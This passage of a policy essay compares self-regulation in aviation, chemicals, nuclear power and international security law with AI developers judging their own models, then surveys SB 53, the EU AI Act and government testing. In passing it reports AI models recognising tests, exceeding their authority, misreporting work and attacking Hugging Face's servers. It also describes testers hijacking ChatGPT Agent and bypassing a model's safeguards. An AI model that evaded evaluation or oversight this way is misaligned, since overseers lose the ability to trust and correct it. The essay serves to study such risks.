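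The FAA also made a serious mistake, which shows that an independent judge can decide badly even when it has an alarming estimate. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime without a fix. The agency warned pilots but let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

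Congress responded in December 2020 with a law that kept delegation but tightened its rules. The FAA must now approve each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf, managers may not interfere with those employees' work, and manufacturers must disclose more about safety-critical systems. In 2019, the FAA had taken over the final safety check on each new MAX. In September 2025, it began letting Boeing do some of these checks again, with Boeing and the FAA alternating weeks.

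The case for keeping delegation is reasonable. The manufacturer's engineers know the plane best, and air travel became extremely safe while the FAA relied on them. But their expertise helps the regulator only if it learns about the problems they find.

### Two voluntary codes

Companies sometimes write a common code so that no firm has to be careful alone. The US chemical industry launched one, Responsible Care, in 1989, five years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and badly damaged the industry's reputation. Members of the main trade association promised to follow codes on pollution, accidents and dealing with the public. Nobody outside a company checked whether it followed the codes, and the association had no explicit penalties for members that didn't.

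*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) used federal records of toxic releases to compare members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary code, with other chemical companies. Members did not clean up any faster. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to keep effective without explicit sanctions, because some firms will take the benefits of the code without doing the work.

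A member could still have credited the code for falling pollution. The whole industry was getting cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and greater efficiency, Lenox said in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The comparison with non-members exposed the problem. AI companies that adopt safety frameworks may also become safer for other reasons, but nearly every leading developer now publishes a framework, so few are left to compare them with.

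Lenox (2004) points out in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. A firm therefore has reason to want a code, but also to leave the effort to others. A firm with a poor record may be especially keen to join, because membership makes it look like the careful firms. The trade association behind Responsible Care later replaced its old codes and introduced a security programme with outside verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King considers Responsible Care much improved and credits the research with contributing to the improvement.

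In 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Who joins | Members of the trade association | Every US operator of a commercial nuclear plant |
| Who checks | Each company checks itself | Visiting teams, including engineers from other operators |
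| What a bad result costs | No explicit penalty | Pressure from other chief executives and higher insurance costs |
| Who stands behind it | Regulators who do not enforce the code | A regulator that can close the plant |

INPO's members have a direct interest in one another's safety. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, every other operator must contribute, up to roughly $160 million for each of its reactors. Another meltdown might also turn the public against all of them. An engineer inspecting another company's plant therefore has good reason to find its faults.

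Even so, INPO needed the regulator. It had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent a scathing assessment to the company that ran the plant, and the company's two top executives soon left.

People usually judge INPO a success because American reactors became much more reliable. They produced less than 60% of their potential output around 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s, while serious incidents became rarer. This suggests that INPO helped, but the regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and since every operator joined INPO, there are no non-members to compare them with. INPO also missed a deep hole that acid had eaten in the reactor lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Workers discovered it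 in 2002, and the regulator had missed it too. INPO keeps its plant reports confidential, which may encourage operators to be candid but prevents the public from checking its work.

### What carries over to AI

The successful schemes did not exclude insiders, since many of INPO's inspectors work in the industry. But like the auditors in Gujarat's new system, those inspectors gained nothing from a favourable finding. Both groups also inspected plants in person, and a regulator could penalise a plant for a bad finding. German supervisors were powerful too, but they let banks produce their own risk estimates. The FAA could have grounded the MAX at any time, but it relied on Boeing to tell it of any reason to do so.

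Some of this would be easy to copy. A developer could already let somebody else assign and pay its outside testers, without any advance in AI science. INPO's system of peer inspection would be harder to reproduce. In 1979 most American electricity companies had regional monopolies, so they lost no customers by showing other companies' engineers around. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, and fear that visitors will take their best ideas. A disaster at one developer might bring restrictions on all of them, but no law makes them pay for each other's accidents.

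The biggest difference between these industries and AI is measurement. The Gujarat auditors and the engineering colleges used the same equipment and procedures, so when they disagreed, it was fairly clear who was wrong. No agreed instrument measures whether a model could help start a pandemic or escape human control. Unannounced visits are useful partly because a factory could otherwise run its filters only on the day of an audit, but they may not work on a model that can recognise a test, as Astra often did.

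Bank regulators could also compare banks' predictions with what happened. If a bank predicts that 1.8% of 50,000 loans will default (900 loans) and 2.5% do (1,250), the gap is too large to blame on bad luck. Now suppose AI companies release 20 models a year and estimate that each has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, when the real chance is one in 100. They would have underestimated the danger tenfold, but there would still be an 82% chance of a year passing without a catastrophe to reveal the error.

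Nuclear operators partly avoid this problem by counting smaller failures, such as unplanned shutdowns, which happen often enough to show which plants are run worse. AI developers could similarly count cases where a model exceeds its authority or misreports its work, the faults that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. They would need to agree on what to count and let someone else recount a sample. Nobody yet knows how well such failures predict a catastrophe.

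## Are AI developers like states that judge their own security?

Factories, banks and aircraft makers have regulators. But a state that fears an attack often has nobody who can rule on the danger in time, so it judges for itself, acts, and argues about it afterwards. International lawyers have debated when that is acceptable for almost two centuries. Frontier developers also act on dangers that few outsiders have examined closely, so the lawyers' answers may apply to them too.

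### Striking first

Anticipatory self-defence is a state's use of force against an attack that it says is imminent but has not begun. The usual test for it comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that rebels against British rule in Canada were using in December 1837 to bring supplies across the Niagara River. A British force crossed to the American side at night, set the boat on fire and sent it towards the falls. At least one American died. The following May, the American minister in London demanded redress for this "breach of American sovereignty", according to Naval Marine Archive's *The case of Alexander McLeod*.

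In 1841 the US secretary of state, Daniel Webster, wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Even then, Britain could use only as much force as the need required. Lord Ashburton, the British envoy, accepted this test in 1842 and argued that the raid had met it, though he regretted that Britain had not apologised at once. Webster let the matter drop without agreeing about the facts or about whether the raid had met the test.

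Lawyers now usually ask whether the attack was imminent, whether force was necessary (a milder step would not have worked) and whether it was proportionate (no greater than the defence required). Article 51 of the UN Charter, from 1945, preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has dealt with the matter. It also requires the state to tell the Council immediately what it has done.

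The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, has applied these conditions in its rulings. In 1986, when it ruled for Nicaragua against the United States, it counted the lack of a report as evidence against the American claim of self-defence. In the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003, it held that necessity is "strict and objective", so a state gets no leeway for sincerely believing that force was necessary.

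It is harder to settle how imminent an attack must be. Some lawyers take "if an armed attack occurs" literally and think a state must wait until the attack starts. Others would let it strike when an attack is about to start, as Webster's test does. A third group argues that a state's last chance to stop an attack may come long before the attack itself. In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed that states facing terrorist threats weigh how likely an attack is, how much harm it would do, and whether there will be another opportunity to prevent it. This approach makes sense for a hidden bomb, but outsiders can see troops massing at a border much more easily than they can check a forecast. In 2004 a UN panel suggested a compromise in which a state may act alone against an imminent attack but should take a more distant danger to the Security Council.

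Israel acted against a distant danger on 7 June 1981, when its aircraft destroyed Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor near Baghdad. It said Iraq planned to make nuclear weapons there, and that bombing the reactor after it started up could have spread radiation over the city. All 15 members of the UN Security Council, including the United States, voted for *Security Council resolution 487 (1981)*, which condemned the attack as a "clear violation of the Charter". Israel refused to comply, as the UN General Assembly noted in *Resolution 36/27*. The strike may also have backfired. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that it pushed Iraq into a larger, secret weapons programme, although defenders of the strike credit it with delaying an Iraqi bomb.

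In 2002 the US government argued that the concept of an imminent threat had to be adapted to weapons of mass destruction. But when the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003, their legal justification rested mainly on older Security Council resolutions. Britain's attorney general had advised in private that international law recognised a right to pre-empt only an imminent attack. Inspectors later found no stockpiles of the weapons the invaders had feared. Britain's official inquiry concluded in 2016, 13 years after the invasion, that ministers had presented the threat with "a certainty that was not justified".

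In June 2025, Israel attacked Iran's nuclear and missile programmes, and nine days later the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. Israel told the Security Council that it faced an existential and imminent threat. The United States reported its strikes under Article 51 as collective self-defence, and said it had aimed to destroy Iran's ability to enrich uranium. US intelligence had assessed in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, but the day before Israel attacked, the board of the UN's nuclear watchdog had found Iran in breach of its obligations.

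Iran called the strikes aggression, and the UN secretary-general called the American ones a dangerous escalation. The G7 leaders had affirmed Israel's right to defend itself. The Security Council adopted no resolution on the strikes. The United States, which had joined in condemning Israel in 1981, could in 2025 veto any condemnation of itself. The duty to report still led to a public explanation that other governments and lawyers could dispute.

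### Who decides what security requires?

Some treaties go further and include a self-judging clause, which lets a state decide for itself whether an exception, usually national security, applies. In *Norwegian Loans*, a 1957 case, France lost because of a self-judging clause it had written. It had accepted the International Court's authority except over matters within its own national jurisdiction "as understood by the Government of the French Republic". It then sued Norway over bonds that French investors wanted repaid at their value in gold. States accept the court's authority on a reciprocal basis, so Norway could use France's exception too. The court dismissed the case after Norway did so.

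One of the judges, Hersch Lauterpacht, objected to the exception itself. He wrote that an instrument is not legally valid if a party is "entitled to determine the existence of its obligation". If France could end its duty by declaring that the duty did not apply, it had never accepted one. Safety frameworks are open to much the same objection when the developer alone decides whether its model has crossed a threshold. Most are voluntary policies, not treaties, so the objection doesn't make them invalid, but it is a reason to be careful about calling them commitments. France's defeat is also a warning about clauses that let developers relax their safeguards in response to a rival, since the rival can adopt the same clause.

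The best-known security exception is Article XXI of GATT, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. It lets a state take "any action which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including war "or other emergency in international relations". For decades, governments disagreed about whether the words "it considers" left the whole decision to the state.

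The first ruling came in 2019, in *Russia: Traffic in Transit*. Ukraine had complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) that Russia was restricting Ukrainian goods on their way to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia invoked the exception and, with American support, argued that the panel had no power to review its decision. The panel disagreed, but left part of the judgement to Russia:

| Question | Who decides |
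|---|---|
| Was there a war or other emergency in international relations? | The panel, from the facts |
| What are the state's essential security interests? | The state, in good faith |
| Were the measures necessary to protect them? | The state, unless its measures have no plausible connection to those interests |

Russia won because its relations with Ukraine had plainly been in an emergency since 2014. The panel added that the further a state's situation is from armed conflict, the more detail it must give about its security interests. A year later, Saudi Arabia failed the test before another panel. It had cut ties with Qatar and claimed that security also excused its failure to prosecute a pirate broadcaster that was showing a Qatari company's programmes, but the panel saw no plausible connection between that failure and Saudi Arabia's security.

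This kind of review could suit a developer that says its evidence is too sensitive or too technical for outsiders to reassess. A reviewer could leave some of the judgement to the company but still check that it ran the tests it described and that its response was plausibly connected to the results.

The United States did not accept such review of its own decisions. In 2018 it imposed tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium, citing national security. In December 2022, panels in cases brought by China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye found no emergency of the kind Article XXI requires. The US government replied that the WTO had no authority to second-guess its security decisions. It then appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had been unable to hear cases since 2019 because the United States was blocking the appointment of new judges, so the rulings remain unresolved. The tariffs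 still had consequences for the United States, because the European Union, China and several others had responded in 2018 with tariffs on American goods, without waiting for a ruling.

### States and developers compared

A developer resembles a state in some of these respects more than in others:

| | State that strikes first | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the harm of a mistake | Mainly people in the state it attacks, and then its own citizens | Potentially anyone, including people who never use its models |
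| Higher authority | The Security Council, where five states have a veto | The courts, legislature and regulators of its own country |
| Duty to give reasons | An immediate report to the Council | Its own policy, and a few disclosure laws |
| Review afterwards | Slow and uncommon | Lawsuits and investigations, which may come too late |
| Retaliation | Force, sanctions or tariffs | Lost customers, or penalties from a government |
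| Democratic mandate | Often, from its own citizens | None |

The biggest difference is that a developer has a government above it, which can fine it, inspect it or shut it down. States judge their own danger because no world government can do it for them, much like people in Locke's state of nature, who have no common judge. Developers judge themselves largely because legislators have allowed it, and legislators could change their minds. A company therefore has a weaker excuse than a state for saying that nobody else could decide. The excuse is strongest in an emergency, or where no public body yet has the skill to judge.

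The comparison is stronger because both states and developers hold information that outsiders lack. A government that strikes first often relies on secret intelligence, and a developer relies on tests, models and usage records that outsiders see only with its permission. The developer's advantage may be even larger. UN inspectors could visit suspected weapons sites in Iraq before the invasion, but an outside tester who spends three days with a model, as Apollo Research did with Astra, depends heavily on what the developer provides. Having more information does not guarantee good judgement, however. The governments with secret intelligence on Iraq were wrong about its weapons, and secrecy made it harder for anyone else to correct them.

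Developers also lack an elected government's mandate. Voters can remove leaders who start a foolish war, although the people those leaders bomb have no vote. The users and bystanders a developer puts at risk cannot vote out its chief executive. Many states are also more cautious because a state they attack will probably retaliate. People harmed by an unsafe model may be able to sue, but they cannot threaten the company in advance.

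The comparison also depends on what the developer does. A company that delays its own model leaves customers somewhat worse off, but it isn't attacking anyone, and it would be strange to demand proof of an overwhelming emergency before letting it be careful. A company that releases a dangerous model because a rival might release a worse one is more like a state that strikes first, because it exposes other people to harm now over something somebody else may do later. That company would bear the burden of proof under the law of self-defence.

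### Holding back Mythos

Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to withhold Claude Mythos Preview from general release falls between these two cases. The company was restraining its own product, but it was also choosing who would get a powerful tool for finding security flaws and who would go without. Applying the four self-defence conditions to the decision gives mixed results.

Necessity depends on whether a milder step would have worked. Anthropic could have released the model with its most dangerous cyber abilities blocked, as OpenAI later did with Astra. That would have given more people the model's other benefits, but it would have worked only if the blocks held. To judge that, an outsider would need to see how easily testers got round the blocks, since a general promise to be careful would not be enough.

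Anthropic had a fairly good case on imminence. It did not need to predict when a particular criminal would attack, because a general release would have given criminals immediate access to the model. A company can withdraw access later, but it cannot undo attacks already made with the model, so the last good opportunity to prevent them was before release. Anthropic could still only forecast how soon serious attacks would have followed.

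On proportionality, the restriction did less harm than complete secrecy would have, because Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations for defensive security work through Project Glasswing. The harm fell on firms outside the programme, some of which presumably also had software worth protecting. A defensive measure should also end when it is no longer needed. Access was still restricted almost six months later, and by then Anthropic should have been able to explain why the danger remained.

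Anthropic did best on reporting. Article 51 requires a state to report only after it has acted. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several government agencies before anyone outside the company could use Mythos, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). But the company chose which officials to brief and what to tell them, and the briefings gave them no formal power to reverse its decision.

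### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The same court order concerns a decision that the US government was much less willing to leave to Anthropic. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under contracts that barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI kills without a person making the decision. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked the company to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

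Anthropic and the Pentagon each claimed the right to decide what was safe. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's March 2026 *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Anthropic said that Claude was not ready for either use, while the Pentagon said that it, not a private company, must decide what its AI tools could safely do.

Anthropic's two restrictions rest on different kinds of argument. It said that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave, and a developer is well placed to know how reliable its model is. Its main objection to mass surveillance was that AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law did not anticipate. It also raised a technical concern, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its users intended. But how much surveillance a country should allow is a political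 question, and Anthropic's knowledge of its model gives it no special authority to answer it.

The Pentagon's position also has a reasonable basis. Thayer (2026), writing in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* for a think tank that backs the Pentagon in this case, argues that the military faces operational uncertainty if a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. According to Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic, its leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception.

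That accusation overstates the company's power. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its restrictions, because it couldn't see what the military asked Claude and couldn't alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the government makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Refusing to sell a product for one purpose gives a company much less power than a veto would, provided the buyer can go elsewhere. Hegseth himself told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns.

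On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence work. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two declarations seem contradictory. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it.

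The formal designation followed on 3 March, under two laws. The first, known as section 3252, sets conditions much like those for self-defence. The defence secretary must state in writing that excluding the supplier is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and must notify Congress. But the government was judging its own case. Michael, who had spent months negotiating with Anthropic, wrote the four-page memorandum that called the company an unacceptable threat to national security. The day after the designation, he emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "we are very close here".

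Anthropic challenged the two designations in two courts, which reached opposite results:

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts as a risk under the law in question | An "adversary" who may sabotage or "subvert" a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Less intrusive measures | No sign that the Pentagon had considered any | The Pentagon could reasonably choose a "clean break" |
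| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for criticising it | The cause was a contract dispute and not Anthropic's speech |
| Chance to respond | Anthropic should have had one beforehand | One afterwards was enough |

The wording of the laws explains part of the difference. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the appeals judges thought the California court had reasonably found no bad motive. They held that the second law did not require a bad motive, because Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude simply by training it to refuse certain tasks. But the courts interpreted similar events in incompatible ways when they considered free speech and the right to respond.

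The courts also differed in how closely they examined the government's reasons. Judge Rita Lin in California compared the claimed danger with what officials had done, including their continuing talks with Anthropic about using Mythos. The D.C. Circuit deferred more to the Pentagon. In April it refused to suspend the ban, citing the "active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, one judge called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The difference is a little like that between the International Court, which leaves no discretion about necessity, and the trade panel, which asked only whether Russia's measures were plausible.

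The California ruling seems more persuasive on the facts. The government first warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation, then dropped that argument and relied on the possibility that the company would tamper with a future version. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. A buyer can reasonably worry about the next version of a product it doesn't fully understand, but the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other companies' models. That worry could justify changing suppliers, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but it doesn't explain why only Anthropic received the label.

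The D.C. Circuit's reading could also apply well beyond AI. National Law Review warns that a software company could count as a risk because it can cut off a customer who doesn't pay. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

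Both rulings remain in force. The second law lets the government keep Claude out of Pentagon systems and contractors' work for the Pentagon, but the government cannot enforce Hegseth's order that contractors cut all ties with Anthropic. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The government's appeal against an earlier order in the California case was still open in October, according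 to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

The dispute complicates the idea that a developer's government can simply take over as judge, because the Pentagon was a customer that wanted fewer restrictions and so also had a stake in the answer. But within six months, a judge had made officials produce their reasons, tested those reasons against the evidence and blocked part of what they had done, which nobody could do to the governments that invaded Iraq.

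### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Governments may also judge the danger of AI projects in other countries. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) considers how they might respond. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper argues that the first state to build AI far more capable than people could use it to dominate other states, or could lose control of it. Rivals could not safely accept either outcome, so they would try to stop the project before it succeeded.

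Those rivals could begin with spying, move on to cyberattacks that quietly spoil a model's training, and in the extreme bomb data centres or the power plants that supply them. Each major power would know that the others could do this, so none could expect to win a race for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think it already describes the major powers' position. To make it more stable, they suggest governments spell out how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let each other inspect AI projects.

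The comparison with nuclear weapons is imperfect because, under MAIM, states threaten to act before a rival has attacked anyone, based on what the rival's AI may soon be able to do. Nuclear deterrence mostly threatens a response to an attack, which is hard to miss. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that governments could miss a real breakthrough or strike because of a false alarm. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in *Refining MAIM* (2025), argues that deterrence would need clearer conditions for when a state would act. Sabotage might also only delay a rival, which could keep copies of its models and rebuild.

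False alarms become more likely as more governments watch for danger. This is another case of the unilateralist's curse, but here a government that misjudges the danger may start a war.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply to the critics that a threat can deter even when its limits are vague and monitoring is imperfect, as Cold War threats did. They also think states will want to stop a rival from gaining a decisive lead whether or not the policy has a name. This is a fair point, and agreeing on limits and inspections beforehand would be better than improvising in a crisis. But the point supports those precautions more strongly than it supports threatening sabotage.

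Bombing a data centre would also be hard to defend in law. The UN Charter bans both the threat and the use of force, and Osirak is a close precedent for destroying a facility because of what it might later produce. Secretly corrupting a training run might not count as force, but it could still break other rules against interfering in another country. A government that believed its survival was at stake might attack anyway, but it would have to persuade other governments that a forecast about software justified the attack.

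Developers' own thresholds could become part of that forecast. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are especially worried about AI that improves AI with little human help, and in November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated research. Under MAIM, a rival government might treat such an announcement as a reason to prepare sabotage. Developers, and the governments that protect them, would then have a security reason to keep quiet about the threshold crossings that outsiders most need to know about.

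## Who outside the company can check its judgement today?

Outsiders can question a developer's threshold decision only if they know about it, so any check starts with someone outside the company seeing the evidence. That person may also be free to publish what they saw. A few public bodies can try to stop the company.

| | Can they see the evidence? | Can they publish it? | Can they stop the company? |
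|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Yes, it can demand documents and test models | Partly, because it must protect trade secrets | Yes, within the EU |
| California's attorney general | Through court proceedings | In court filings | Only by persuading a judge |
| British and American government testers | Whatever the company agrees to share | Often, but sometimes only after a release | No |
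| METR at Anthropic | Nearly as much as staff can | Yes, with some redactions | No |
| OpenAI's outside assessors | Selected models, records and staff | Partly | No |

No developer needs approval from anyone on this list before it releases a model.

### Laws that hold a company to its own words

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) puts its heaviest duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with over 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It doesn't specify how probable the harm must be, and the company decides which model abilities would signal such a risk and how to test for them.

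In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated changes before signing it, and the final law omits the ban and closely follows California's.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. Its voluntary Code of Practice gives them a way to show that they comply. Companies that sign the Code's safety and security chapter must cover four dangers: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. But they write their own criteria for acceptable risk. The Act also binds Meta, which refused to sign the Code, and xAI, which signed only the safety and security chapter.

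| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the thresholds | The developer | The developer | The developer, for dangers the Code lists |
| Routine reports | A framework reviewed yearly, and a public report with each new frontier model | Similar to California's | A framework and a report on each model, sent to the EU's AI Office |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
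| Who can act | The attorney general can sue for a fine | The attorney general can sue, and a new state office can add rules | The Commission can fine a company, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |

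Under all three laws, the developer writes most of the standard that the government enforces against it. This gives companies a reason to promise less. Suppose one company promises ten tests and runs nine, while another promises two and runs both. The first company knows far more about its model, but only it risks a fine, because it broke its commitment.

Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary policy. It explained that the voluntary policy describes what it considers best practice, which may go beyond the law or differ from it. The separation also protects Anthropic, because if the Responsible Scaling Policy were its legal framework under SB 53, a lapse like the late tests it disclosed in 2024 could lead to a fine.

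Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, describes Anthropic's compliance document as much thinner, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed it, because it is so easy to follow. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, likewise complains that Anthropic has one submission for the law and another "for real". OpenAI also has a separate document for legal requirements. I think the split is a predictable response to the law, because a company that could be fined for missing its own targets will want to keep its harder targets in a different document.

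There is a reasonable case for writing the law this way. Gallagher reports that the policy analyst Dean Ball has argued that AI is changing too quickly for legislators to define the best standards, and that people who understand the technology should lead. A detailed statute from 2023 might have required tests that models now pass easily. SB 53 also puts some useful pressure on companies, even those that have promised little. It bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it protects employees who assess such risks if they report a danger to the authorities. A company that significantly changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

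### What happens when a company seems to break its word

In February 2026, soon after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had breached the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied, based on its narrower reading of the framework.

Only the attorney general can enforce SB 53, and he has announced no finding on the allegation. To reach one, he would have to decide what OpenAI's framework meant. A company that writes its own standard benefits from unclear wording, since it can argue that it followed a reasonable interpretation.

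The penalty is also tiny for companies this large. Gallagher compares the $1 million maximum with OpenAI's valuation at the time, $730 billion. A proportional fine for a household worth $730,000 would be one dollar. The EU's limit is much higher, at up to $600 million for a company with $20 billion in annual sales.

The attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since sued OpenAI over its models' attack on Hugging Face. But his suit, filed on 16 November, relies on California's older laws against public nuisances and unfair competition, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He alleges that OpenAI failed to secure and monitor its tests, and that the attack was one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major developer has found.

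The older laws may be more useful here. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, whereas SB 53 provides only for a fine. SB 53's duty to report incidents is also narrow. It covers a loss of control that kills or injures someone, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An AI that breaks into another company's servers without hurting anyone may fit neither description.

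A court order could be a powerful check on OpenAI, but it would come months or years after the attack. Bonta also alleges that nobody knows the full extent of OpenAI's violations because the company has not been open about them. His office can ask for a remedy, but it depends on evidence from inside OpenAI.

State laws may not last, either. Gallagher reports that in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, but did not propose any federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent verification.

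### Government testers

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models for dangers such as cyberattack and biological weapons. Developers give them access voluntarily. CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models with CAISI before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

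In their first joint test, the two institutes evaluated an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that the model completed 90% of the cyber tasks below expert level in one set of tests and 36% of those at apprentice level in another. Testers who tried to bypass its safeguards got answers it should have refused to give. The institutes had access to the model before its release but published their results in November 2024, four weeks after Anthropic released it.

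Governments can also find faults that a company has missed. In 2025 CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. CAISI's testers first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a trick that hijacks the AI agent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains that the full attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the agent's user on other websites. CAISI had early access to learn how the system worked, but did its later attack testing on the version OpenAI had released.

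Access also varies between companies. In one round of tests, the British institute could read the full chain of thought of three Claude models but not of GPT-5, so it had less chance of noticing when GPT-5 recognised that it was being tested.

Testers have no guaranteed time before a release. With Astra, they had less than four weeks between OpenAI's August announcement and the release. The British institute published its worrying results more than three weeks after the release.

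Neither institute can order a company to delay a release. Either could warn ministers or the public, and a developer would find it awkward to release a model after a government body had called it dangerous. But testing is voluntary, so a company that expects a bad result could offer less access next time, or none. The institutes therefore have some reason to stay on good terms with the companies they test, even though taxpayers fund their work.

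### Reviews of the company's own reasoning

A private reviewer can examine how a company reached its conclusion as well as what its model can do. METR has done this for Anthropic since a pilot risk report in 2025. METR says Anthropic gave it existing internal documents, answered its questions in writing and let it interview key employees.

Anthropic gave METR five passages missing from the public version of its February 2026 risk report, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about automated research but not the company's argument for it.

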